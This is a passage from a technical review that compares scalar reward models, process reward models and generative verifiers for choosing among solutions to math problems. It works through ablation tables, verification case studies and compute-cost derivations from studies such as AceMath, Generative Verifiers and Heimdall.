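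| Training problems | About 7,500 | 618,000 | 356,000 |
| Solutions per problem | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Source of solutions | One generator | Qwen models of several sizes | Mainly 14 models from several developers |
| Output | One number after each token | One number | One number |
| Loss | Squared error | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry |

### Changing one part of the recipe

The researchers also ran ablations, training versions of the AceMath reward models with one part of the recipe changed. The figures are average best-of-8 accuracies on AceMath-RewardBench. The table lists the three alternative losses at 7 billion parameters in the order *AceMath* discusses them.

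| Change | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.41% | 69.53% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as the backbone | 66.93% (−0.48) | 69.09% (−0.44) |
| Solutions drawn at random, without sorting | 67.07% (−0.34) | |
| Bradley–Terry loss on separate pairs | 67.33% (−0.08) | |
| Cross-entropy loss | 66.93% (−0.48) | 68.66% (−0.87) |
| Squared-error loss | 66.79% (−0.62) | |

Each of these changes had a much smaller effect than the 5.1-point gap between AceMath-7B-RM and the Skywork model. If the drops from changing the backbone, the sampling and the loss function added up, the worst combination at 7 billion parameters would score 1.44 points lower, which is 28% of the gap. Even the weakest version in the table beat the majority vote by 1.8 points, while the Skywork model fell 2.6 points below it.

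The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Averaging over many draws of candidates reduces the noise from sampling solutions but not the variation between training runs. A difference of 0.08 points, or even 0.48, might change if the researchers retrained the models.

Every version in the ablations learned from correctness labels, so the ablations support the label explanation only indirectly, by making it unlikely that the exact loss or the sorting step produced the gap. Other differences between the AceMath and Skywork models could still explain it, especially the backbone family and the choice of training problems.

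### Backbone and training problems

The backbone ablation replaced one mathematical model with another. AceMath-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Qwen team trained on a very large collection of mathematical text. The Skywork model started from Llama 3.1 8B, a general model.

As solvers, those starting points differ a great deal. When the AceMath researchers trained generators from several base models, the one built on Llama 3.1 8B solved an average of 57.33% of the problems in the seven sets. The one built on the general Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.19%, and the one built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 67.17%. A reward model does a different job, but a ten-point difference in solving makes it plausible that switching to Llama would cost a verifier more than half a point. (AceMath's learning curves do use general backbones, but all from the Qwen2.5 family.)

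By contrast, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a chat reward model, beat the Qwen3 version of the same size on general benchmarks. Neither result shows how the backbone affects the selection of mathematical solutions.

Differences in the training problems probably explain less of the gap, since about half of Skywork's data was mathematical. AceMath had an advantage on GSM8K and MATH because its researchers used training data associated with those two benchmarks but not the other five. AceMath-7B-RM leads the Skywork model by 1.0 point on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH500. Its lead averages 4.7 points on the other five, so most of the gap remains without that advantage.

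AceMath may still have benefited from the amount of mathematics in its training, or from training on solutions by some of the models that generated the test candidates. Ruling out these explanations would require training two reward models from the same backbone on the same solutions, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.

### Scoring a solution without the problem

A reward model can learn to predict correctness without learning to check mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues suspected this of their own verifier because a large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier. They suggested that verifiers may rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". For example, long calculations that trail off might accompany wrong answers often enough to help a verifier predict correctness.

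Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested what such models respond to by changing their input. In one test they removed the problem, showing the reward model only the solution, and in another they shuffled the problems so that each solution appeared with the wrong one. The table gives average accuracy across GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, with 16 candidates for the Skywork models and 8 for the other two.

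| Reward model | Single solution | Normal input | Problem removed | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

With the problem removed, the larger Skywork model kept 2.8 of the 3.0 points that best-of-16 had gained over a single solution. The only outcome reward model in the study, last in the table, lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. This model is the closest in kind to AceMath-RM, so the claim that removing the problem hardly matters applies least well to the models that the label explanation is about.

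Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models score solutions on coherence rather than on whether they answer the question. The last column complicates that reading, because supplying the wrong problem eliminated nearly all of the gain for three of the four models, which would not happen if the models ignored the problem. A simpler reason why a solution can be judged without its problem is that solutions usually restate the quantities they use, so a reader who sees "3 × 12 = 38" can reject the solution without knowing the question.

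The finding does show a limit to what correctness labels can achieve. A model that works mainly from the solution will fail to reject a clean, consistent answer to a misread question. All the models in the study were trained on correctness in some form, so the study provides no evidence on whether chat reward models check solutions more or less thoroughly.

Superficial cues should also do more harm as the number of candidates grows. AceMath-72B-RM showed no sign of this in the range tested, and its average accuracy on solutions from AceMath-7B-Instruct rose from 72.6% with 8 candidates to 74.4% with 128. But the GSM8K verifier's performance started to decline only with more than 400 candidates, so a test with 128 may be too small to show the problem.

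### Process reward models that lost to the vote

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested these models on candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Seven process reward models from other teams averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%, below the 66.2% average for majority voting over eight candidates. This suggests that learning from correctness is not enough to make a good selector.

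Most of those models learned from step labels that their developers had inferred from final answers. The usual method is to stop a solution after a given step and have a language model complete it several times. The Qwen team's version uses eight completions and counts a step as correct if any of them reaches the known answer. This makes labels easy to produce, but many are wrong because a capable model can recover from a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good step.

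Zhang and colleagues also trained their own process reward models, all from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but with different step labels. They tested the models on best-of-8 and on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, and is high only if both accuracies are high.

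| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge (same Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (public PRM800K data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Of the three, the model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at selecting solutions. The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions and differ only in the source of the labels. Switching from completion-based labels to a judge's labels improved error-finding by 6.4 points and made selection 0.6 points worse.

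The likely reason is that best-of-8 counts only the final answer. When people checked a sample of the generator's solutions with correct final answers, a substantial share contained reasoning mistakes, especially on harder problems. A process reward model should mark such solutions down, but doing so can lower its best-of-8 score. Labels based on final answers match this test exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which was trained on such labels, reached 68.9% on best-of-8 but only 38.9 on ProcessBench, well below the much smaller model trained on human labels.

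Training labels help a model select solutions to the extent that they agree with the criterion used to judge its choices. More careful labels can be worse if they measure something else. AceMath's advantage on final-answer benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would select sound proofs.

The scoring rule also put some process reward models at a disadvantage. The Qwen team scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. With labels from completions, each step's score already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying counts the same risk many times. A ten-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step gets 0.35, while a three-step solution that scores 0.8 at every step gets 0.51. Using only the last step's score reverses the order, and Zhang and colleagues found that this rule worked significantly better for models trained on completions.

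The choice of candidates also matters. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B scored 1.4 points below the vote in the Qwen study but 1.3 points above it on AceMath-RewardBench, where the candidates came from eight different generators.

Better labels eventually produced a process reward model that beat the vote. The Qwen team kept only the training examples on which the completions and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. In an early trial, this filter removed about 60% of the data. The final 7-billion-parameter model, which used the same backbone as the models in the table, averaged 67.6% and beat the vote on all seven problem sets.

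The study also contains an informal test of the backbone. The original Math-Shepherd reward model, built on the general model Mistral 7B, averaged 64.2%. When the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the public Math-Shepherd data, it averaged 64.3%. The much stronger mathematical backbone made almost no difference, although noise in the shared labels and the unsuitable scoring rule may have limited both models. Replacing the Math-Shepherd data with the filtered Qwen data, while keeping the same backbone, raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The filtered data also covered different problems and solutions, so the labels may account for only part of the gain.

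## The case that written-out checking matters most

AceMath-RM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM and the process reward models all score solutions without writing out a check. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues argued that this is a handicap in itself, because one reading of a solution misses errors that a written check would expose. They summarized the hypothesis in their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference as "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification".

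A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it reads or writes. A scalar verifier has to do all its checking in one pass over the solution, without writing down intermediate results. To catch a wrong step, it may need to recalculate a quantity, carry the result forward and compare it with the stated answer. A generative verifier can do these steps one at a time, because each result it writes becomes part of the text it reads next.

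### A score from a single word

The simplest verifier in the study writes no check. It reads a problem x, a candidate solution y and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", which the formulas below call I. Training makes "Yes" the likely next word after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. The score is the probability of "Yes":

r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Using the probability instead of the word itself lets the verifier rank two solutions that would both get a "Yes".

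Although it answers in words, this direct verifier is mathematically very close to a scalar one. Let z_Yes and z_No be the model's raw outputs for the two words, and suppose that training leaves almost no probability for any other word. Then

p(Yes) = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No)) = σ(z_Yes − z_No)

Training the direct verifier to output the right word therefore minimises binary cross-entropy, as the scalar baseline's training did, with z_Yes − z_No in place of a single raw output. The direct verifier has a better starting point, though, because pretraining has already linked "Yes" and "No" to answering questions.

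### Solving and checking together

A generative verifier still produces text, so it can go on learning to write solutions while it learns to judge them. The usual loss for training on a text y of T tokens is

L_text = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Zhang and colleagues added two such losses together:

L = L_text(verification examples) + λ × L_text(correct solutions)

They set λ to 1/4 for GSM8K. Adding the second term improved verification on every task they tried, whether or not the verifier wrote a check, but too large a λ made verification worse. Training on written checks also made the model better at producing correct solutions.

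Cobbe and colleagues kept training their verifier to predict text. The scalar baseline in *Generative Verifiers* did not get this training, so both generative verifiers had an extra advantage over it.

### Where the written checks come from

A verifier needs examples to learn to write checks. Zhang and colleagues call these examples rationales, and for GSM8K they generated them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 Google model that also wrote the candidate solutions.

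Asking a model to check solutions step by step and keeping the rationales that reach the right verdict works poorly, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the model follows the solution 60% of the time, always judges it correctly when it does, and guesses the other 40% of the time. This method then keeps 60% + 20% = 80% of the rationales, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses.

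The researchers therefore gave the model more help:

1. They took about 7,200 training problems, sampled 50 solutions to each, and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones.
2. They asked Gemini to grade each solution as a mathematics teacher would, with another solution that reached the right answer in view.
3. They discarded rationales whose verdict disagreed with the known mark.
4. They kept the rationales for a solution only if more than half of them had agreed with that mark.

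The reference solution makes errors easier to find, so fewer rationales depend on luck. If it raised the share of solutions the model follows from 60% to 90%, lucky guesses would make up about 5% of the rationales the filter keeps. The verifier never sees the reference solution in training or in use.

The fourth step filters out solutions that may have been marked wrongly. If the answer-checking software rejects a correct answer, most rationales should still end with a verdict of "correct". The filter then removes the solution because the majority verdict conflicts with the software's mark. The researchers describe this filter only for rationales, so the scalar baseline may have been trained on noisier labels.

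With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, Zhang and colleagues reached 91.7% on GSM8K using rationales guided by a reference solution and 87.8% using unguided ones. Training on several rationales per solution also helped. The researchers suspect this keeps the verifier from learning the mistakes in any single rationale.

### Averaging the checks

The full verifier first writes a check v after the instruction "Let's verify step by step", here I_CoT. It then answers the same Yes/No question as before:

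r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v, I)

Because v is sampled, another attempt may find an error that the first one missed. The final score is an average over K checks:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, vᵢ, I), summed over i = 1 to K

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but the formula averages probabilities and does not count verdicts.

Suppose 80% of checks accept a correct solution and 25% accept an incorrect one. If each solution is checked once and scored only by the verdict, the correct solution scores higher 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75), the two tie 35% of the time, and the incorrect one scores higher 5% of the time. If each is checked 32 times independently, the gap between their average scores has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the incorrect solution almost never scores higher.

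Averaging cannot correct an error that most checks share, any more than extra comparisons can correct a biased judge.

### The song-writing problem

In one GSM8K problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The question is what percentage of her time she spent editing. The total is 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, so the answer is 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%.

The candidate solution converts the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours when it adds up the total but not when it divides. It writes (90 / 7.5) × 100 = 12%, which is also an arithmetic error, since the left-hand side is 1,200. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.84. According to Zhang and colleagues, it probably missed the mistake because 12 looks like a sensible percentage.

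In the printed check, the generative verifier marks the division as wrong, replaces 90 with 1.5 and gets 20%. The average score over 32 checks was 0.25. If each check ended in a near-certain Yes or No, about eight of them accepted the wrong answer.

The printed check also mistakenly marks the line that adds up the total as incorrect. The reason given is that the 90 minutes should be converted first, but the check then repeats the sum already in the solution.

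The appendix to *Generative Verifiers* has more cases of this kind. The table gives those with both scores printed, apart from the streaming example.

| Problem | Candidate solution | Scalar score | Average generative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent editing a song | Wrong | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Points on a 60-question quiz | Wrong | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Tennis balls retrieved in the first set | Wrong | 0.94 | 0.33 |
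| Ice-cream scoops for $6 | Wrong | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| Equation of a line (from MATH) | Wrong | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Weeks needed to lose weight | Correct | 0.04 | 0.51 |

In the last row the scalar verifier made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct solution.

These hand-picked cases also show that a check can reach the right verdict for partly wrong reasons. In the ice-cream problem, the check calculates that Erin gets six scoops and then gives the expected answer as 4. In a problem about two people's ages, the check marks the equation that contains the error as correct and places the error in the last line. Best-of-N uses only the score, but a person who relied on the written explanation would sometimes look for the error in the wrong place.

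### Results on mathematics

For the main mathematical tests, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers built on Google's open Gemma 2 9B model, using only GSM8K problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 candidate solutions to each GSM8K test problem and 32 to each MATH500 problem. The generative verifier scored each candidate using 32 checks.

They also trained a 2-billion-parameter verifier on two string tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of words. A program wrote the training rationales for these tasks, so they contained no errors.

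| Task | Single solution | Best-of-N with written checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (N = 16) | 73.0% | 93.4% | 20.4 |
| MATH500 (N = 32) | 28.0% | 44.6% | 16.6 |
| String tasks (N = 32) | 5.0% | 45.3% | 40.3 |

These gains are measured against no selection. The 16–40% improvement reported in one version of the abstract appears to use the same baseline, so it should not be read as the advantage over a scalar verifier.

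In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the written-check verifier beat both the scalar verifier and majority voting on GSM8K and MATH500. On MATH500, it matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with five candidates, 6.4 times fewer. The corresponding figure on GSM8K was only 1.2. For these benchmarks, the paper shows the results of the scalar verifier and majority voting only in charts, without printing the numbers.

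Exact scores for the scalar verifier are available for a further test on four math subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The verifiers were again trained only on grade-school problems. The last column gives the scalar verifier's gain over a single solution as a share of the generative verifier's gain.

| MMLU subject | Single solution | Scalar verifier | Written checks | Difference | Share of the gain without written checks |
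|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 | 95% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 | 95% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 | 64% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 | 78% |

A scalar verifier trained on correctness labels thus provided most of the improvement in every subject, and nearly all of it in the two easier ones. Writing out checks helped more in the two harder subjects, as the hypothesis predicts, but MMLU has only 100 test questions in each, so a three-point difference is about three questions.

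The size of the advantage also depends on the selection rule. On MATH500, the generative verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidates than the scalar one with best-of-N, but only 2.5 times fewer with weighted voting, which makes up for some of the scalar verifier's bad scores. The researchers' version of weighted voting adds up only the highest few scores for each answer, which worked slightly better than adding them all. On GSM8K, weighted voting raised the generative verifier's accuracy by just 0.1 points, to 93.5%.

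### What the direct verifier reveals

The most important comparison for the architecture explanation is between the scalar verifier and the direct Yes/No verifier. Zhang and colleagues found that the direct verifier performed about as well as the scalar one or slightly better. The direct verifier was also trained to write solutions, unlike the scalar one, so changing the output format alone may have helped even less than the small difference suggests.

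This is to be expected from the formula for the direct score, because replacing a number with the probability of a word changes very little if the model still has to judge the solution after one reading.

The verifier that wrote a check did substantially better than the direct one. On MATH500 with 32 candidates, written checks reached 44.6%, while the direct and scalar verifiers must both have scored below 40%, because the scale of the chart comparing them ends below that level. The gain must therefore come from the written check and what goes with it.

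That could still have several explanations, because the verifier that writes out its checks also averages over 32 of them and trains on much more detailed text.

Averaging accounts for only part of the gain. On college mathematics, a single written check could beat the scalar verifier's 53.0%, and averaging 32 checks raised the result to 56.1%. On GSM8K, averaging just two sampled checks beat one check written without random sampling.

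The training text is harder to rule out as a source of the benefit. A scalar or direct verifier is trained only on whether each solution is right or wrong. A rationale also shows which step is wrong and what it should have been, so a hundred-token rationale gives the verifier a hundred tokens to learn from, while a direct verifier gets one word. If part of the benefit comes from this extra detail, the architecture explanation overlaps with the label explanation.

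The comparison of guided and unguided rationales supports this reading. Both verifiers wrote checks, and only the quality of the training rationales differed, yet accuracy changed by 3.9 points. That is more than the advantage over the scalar verifier in any of the four MMLU subjects, although the benchmarks and model sizes differ. A useful further test, which *Generative Verifiers* does not include, would be to train a verifier on rationales and then have it give a verdict without writing one.

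Writing out a check is not enough without suitable training. The researchers also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to check each GSM8K solution step by step 32 times. It did worse than their trained verifiers of all three sizes, including the 2-billion-parameter one, although Gemini was the more capable model. One possible reason is that the researchers took the majority verdict of Gemini's checks, which would leave many candidates tied if they used it as the score.

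Zhang and colleagues also trained a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the same labels but a different method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model to make one response in each pair more probable than the other, and the model's probability for a solution can then serve as a score. The DPO verifier did worse than the generative verifiers, both those that wrote out checks and those that did not. Correctness labels therefore do not guarantee a good verifier if the training method uses them poorly.

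### How far the comparison reaches

Every trained verifier in *Generative Verifiers* learned from correctness labels, and the study included no chat reward model. It can therefore show that written checks help verifiers trained on those labels, but not how much written checks contribute to the gap between chat reward models and mathematical verifiers. Written checks are not necessary for beating the vote, since AceMath-72B-RM recovered 37% of the possible gain over the vote without writing anything.

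The MATH500 result also depends on transfer. Both verifiers were trained on grade-school problems and then judged competition problems. A scalar verifier may learn cues that work for short arithmetic solutions but fail elsewhere, while recalculating each step is useful for both kinds of problems. AceMath's reward models were trained on a much wider range of mathematics. The 6.4-fold advantage may overstate what written checks would add to a scalar verifier trained on suitable problems.

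Zhang and colleagues made a serious effort to tune the scalar baseline. They tried six learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, and several settings for two methods of limiting overfitting. But the best learning rate was the lowest they tried, so an even lower one might have worked better.

The models are also old. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of MATH500 on one attempt, compared with 78.0% for Llama 3.3 70B in the Weaver experiments. A stronger generator's mistakes may be harder to find. Later studies, such as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), compare scalar and generative verifiers with newer models. The accuracy figures also don't reflect the compute needed to write 32 checks per candidate.

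### Learning to check by trial and error

If a model cannot find the error in a difficult solution, its rationales will not teach a verifier that imitates them to find it. Shi and Jin (2025) avoided this problem by training their verifier, Heimdall, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the successful ones more likely. They started from a reasoning model, which already writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

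Heimdall reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them at any length, and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reward is +1 if this verdict matches the known label and −1 if it does not, regardless of the reasoning. The average reward is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1. Training raised accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%, which corresponds to a rise in average reward from 0.25 to 0.89.

The training problems came from competition websites. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each, and a program graded each one by its final answer. Shi and Jin removed the solutions' hidden reasoning and kept only the final write-up.

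They also dropped every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. On those problems, a verifier could get the full reward by judging whether the problem was easy or hard, without looking for a mistake. Keeping these problems made the trained verifier noticeably less accurate. The Qwen and AceMath teams had removed the same kinds of problems, though for a different reason.

Heimdall's checks grew longer during training. Shi and Jin describe two methods that appear in them. One goes through the solution's steps in order, and the other works backwards by testing whether a result satisfies the problem's conditions, as when a student substitutes a root back into an equation. No one had written examples of either method for Heimdall to train on.

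The 94.5% figure is for solutions to the 2024 AIME, which the researchers also used to choose the best version of the verifier. Taking a majority verdict over as many as 64 checks raised the figure to about 97.5%. On the 2025 AIME, which they did not use to choose the verifier, repeated checking reached about 96.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to do the same job, scored 80.9% on the 2024 solutions and 75.3% on the 2025 ones.

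Accuracy levelled off as the number of checks grew, because some of Heimdall's errors were systematic. It misjudged 17 of 64 solutions to one problem even though the generator solved it 67% of the time, so a problem that is fairly easy to solve can still be hard to verify.

Heimdall was trained only on problems whose final answers could be checked, but human experts who reviewed its checks of mathematical proofs found that it had detected most of the flaws. This is some evidence that training on final-answer labels does not teach a verifier to overlook unsound reasoning.

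To choose among candidates, Shi and Jin combined Heimdall's verdicts with the number of solutions that reached each answer. For N solutions with M checks each, their rule returns the answer a with the largest value of

r(a) − α × ln(NM) / (Nₐ × M + 1)

where r(a) is the average verdict for that answer, Nₐ is the number of solutions that reached it, and α sets the size of the penalty. An answer that appears only once has had few checks, so it needs a higher average to win.

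In the jacket example, N is 8 and each score can be treated as one check, so M is 1. With α = 1, the common mistake of $44 gets 0.275 − 0.416 = −0.14, the correct $48 gets 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, and the confident $64 gets 0.95 − 1.04 = −0.09. The rule returns $48, as weighted voting did. With α below about 0.48, it would return $64.

Shi and Jin applied this rule to a generator that solved 54.2% of the 2025 AIME problems on one attempt. They reached 70.0% using 16 times the computation and 83.3% using more. Voting alone would have produced some of that gain, since it added almost 15 points in Montgomery and colleagues' test on the same competition.

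Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning to written checks in different ways. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) groups generative verifiers by training method and lists one by Mahan and colleagues that learned from preference data. So a verifier that writes out its judgement can learn from the same kind of label as a chat reward model.

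## The case that compute accounts for the advantage

When Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers on GSM8K, every method chose from the same 16 solutions. The generative verifier also wrote 32 checks of each solution, or 512 per problem, while majority voting wrote none. The comparison doesn't account for this extra computation. Majority voting might have done as well or better if the researchers had used the same amount of computation to generate more solutions.

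Compute can explain only part of the advantage over chat reward models, since AceMath-7B-RM beat a Skywork chat reward model that uses about as much compute to score a solution. But compute might account for the extra accuracy of verifiers that write out their checks.

### What a checked solution costs

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked out the cost of checking when the solver and the verifier are the same size. The derivation has four steps:

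1. A model with P parameters does about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes.
2. If a solution takes T_S tokens, S solutions cost 2P × T_S × S.
3. If the verifier writes V checks of each solution, at T_V tokens per check, the checks cost 2P × T_V × S × V.
4. Let λ = T_V / T_S, the length of a check relative to a solution. The total is then 2P × T_S × S(1 + λV).

The factor 2P × T_S is the cost of writing one solution. Dividing by it gives the total in units of one solution:

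C = S(1 + λV)

Voting needs no checks, so V is 0 and the cost is simply S.

Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 for their fine-tuned verifiers because they allowed up to 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute. Doing this for four solutions takes 260 units, about as much compute as a majority vote over 256 solutions.

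These figures are approximate. The value of λ is based on the length limits, not average text lengths. If checks and solutions were equally long, four checked solutions would take 132 units of compute. On the other hand, the formula counts only generated tokens and leaves out the compute a verifier uses to process each solution.

Repeated checking also multiplies the number of passes in training. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that a model learning to check its own work needs N × k passes to write k solutions to each of N questions, and N × k × (1 + m) passes if it also judges each solution m times. *FABSVer* avoids the extra passes by having the model write each solution and its check in a single pass.

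### Voting and checking on the same budget

Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods on 128 problems from MATH. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, then wrote up to 32 checks of each solution, and the system chose a solution by best-of-N.

Judged by the number of solutions alone, the verifier looked efficient, matching voting with a quarter as many. At equal compute, voting did better on small and medium budgets. The verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. If the 3.8% means percentage points, the gain is about five of the 128 problems.

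The formula shows how both comparisons can be true. Generating a quarter as many solutions and checking each one 32 times takes 65 / 4, or about 16, times as much compute as voting. The reported multiple of 8 is lower, presumably because the researchers also tried fewer checks per solution.

They repeated the comparison with other models and tests. The table gives the verifier's compute as a multiple of what voting used.

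| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
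| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, GPQA | Not stated | 2.5% | 256 times |

The multiples vary a great deal, but voting was the better use of a small budget in every row.

The large multiples can mislead because voting levels off. On MATH, it stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point, a user cannot get the extra 3.8% by sampling more solutions to vote on, and has only to decide whether the gain is worth the compute the checks use.

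The checks helped most on hard problems. With 32 checks per solution, the fine-tuned Llama verifier improved on voting by up to 30% on the hardest of MATH's five levels. That gain is relative, so a 30% improvement would raise an accuracy of 40%, for example, to 52%. Voting fails when most of the solutions share a mistake, which happens more often on problems that are hard for the solver.

Shi and Jin's results for Heimdall follow the same pattern. On the 2025 AIME, Heimdall's selections reached 70.0% with 16 times the compute of a single attempt, but majority voting with the same solver levelled off at about 70%. Heimdall's 70.0% is therefore not in itself evidence that checking solutions achieves something voting cannot.

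The later rise to 83.3% is such evidence, but it took 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution, or 16,640 model outputs per problem. On four of the thirty problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct. Heimdall selected the correct solution on one of those four problems, where a vote would have had almost no chance of doing so.

### How to divide the budget

A system that checks its solutions must also divide its compute between writing more solutions and checking each one more often. Singhi and colleagues tested up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and found the best combination at each compute budget C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about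 2.5 times as often.

The exponents were 0.75 for solutions and 0.32 for checks with Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 with Llama 3.3 70B. In all three cases, solutions should grow faster than checks. Shi and Jin reached the same conclusion with Heimdall. They reasoned that correct solutions to a hard problem are rare, and a verifier can't pick one until the solver has produced it.

The exact exponents are not a reliable guide for other systems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) adapted them into a fixed rule for dividing the budget and compared it with the best division in hindsight. Like every other fixed rule in the study, it fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

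The balance between checking and voting also depends on the quality of the checks. Singhi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute to match the accuracy of the same model given only a prompt and two examples. In most cases, the verifiers needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which suggests that single checks were unreliable. A verifier with better training could need fewer, so the point at which checking overtakes voting depends partly on training, the explanation that the compute argument is meant to replace.

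### Thirty-two solutions scored or eight checked

A scalar verifier uses far less compute than a generative one because it produces no text. Montgomery and colleagues measured the difference on the 2025 AIME by timing each task on one NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip. They used a 32-billion-parameter solver, their own 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier and Heimdall.

| Task, for one problem | Arithmetic operations | Time |
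|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring all 32 with the scalar verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Checking all 32 once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | Not stated |
| Checking all 32 twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Scoring added 2% to the arithmetic but only 0.1% to the time, because a model can process many tokens of a finished solution at once. It has to write a check one token at a time. One Heimdall check took about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as writing the solution (λ ≈ 1.5).

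In about 24 minutes, the system could therefore either generate 32 solutions and score them all with the scalar verifier (1,436 seconds) or generate eight and check each one twice with Heimdall (1,441 seconds).

Heimdall did best with two checks per solution. Even with that setting, the scalar verifier combined with the vote was more accurate on any budget below 22.5 minutes, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Above that budget, extra solutions added less accuracy and Heimdall began to do better. With one check per solution, Heimdall was less accurate for every pool of up to 128 solutions.

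The paper's headline figure is a 15.3-point lead for the scalar verifier at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, Heimdall had time for only one or two solutions at that budget, so it had almost nothing to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, when it had time for about four, the lead was 2.8 points.

Heimdall also has about 21 times as many parameters as the scalar verifier. A scalar verifier of Heimdall's size would need roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations to score 32 solutions. By this estimate, size accounts for a factor of about 21 in the 76-fold difference in compute, and writing out the check accounts for a factor of only about 3.5. A larger scalar verifier might also pick correct solutions more often, so the accuracy results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of writing out the check.

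### Pessimistic verification

The scalar verifier did well only when the selection rule also counted votes. Montgomery and colleagues tried weighted voting and pessimistic verification, a rule Shi and Jin had devised for Heimdall.

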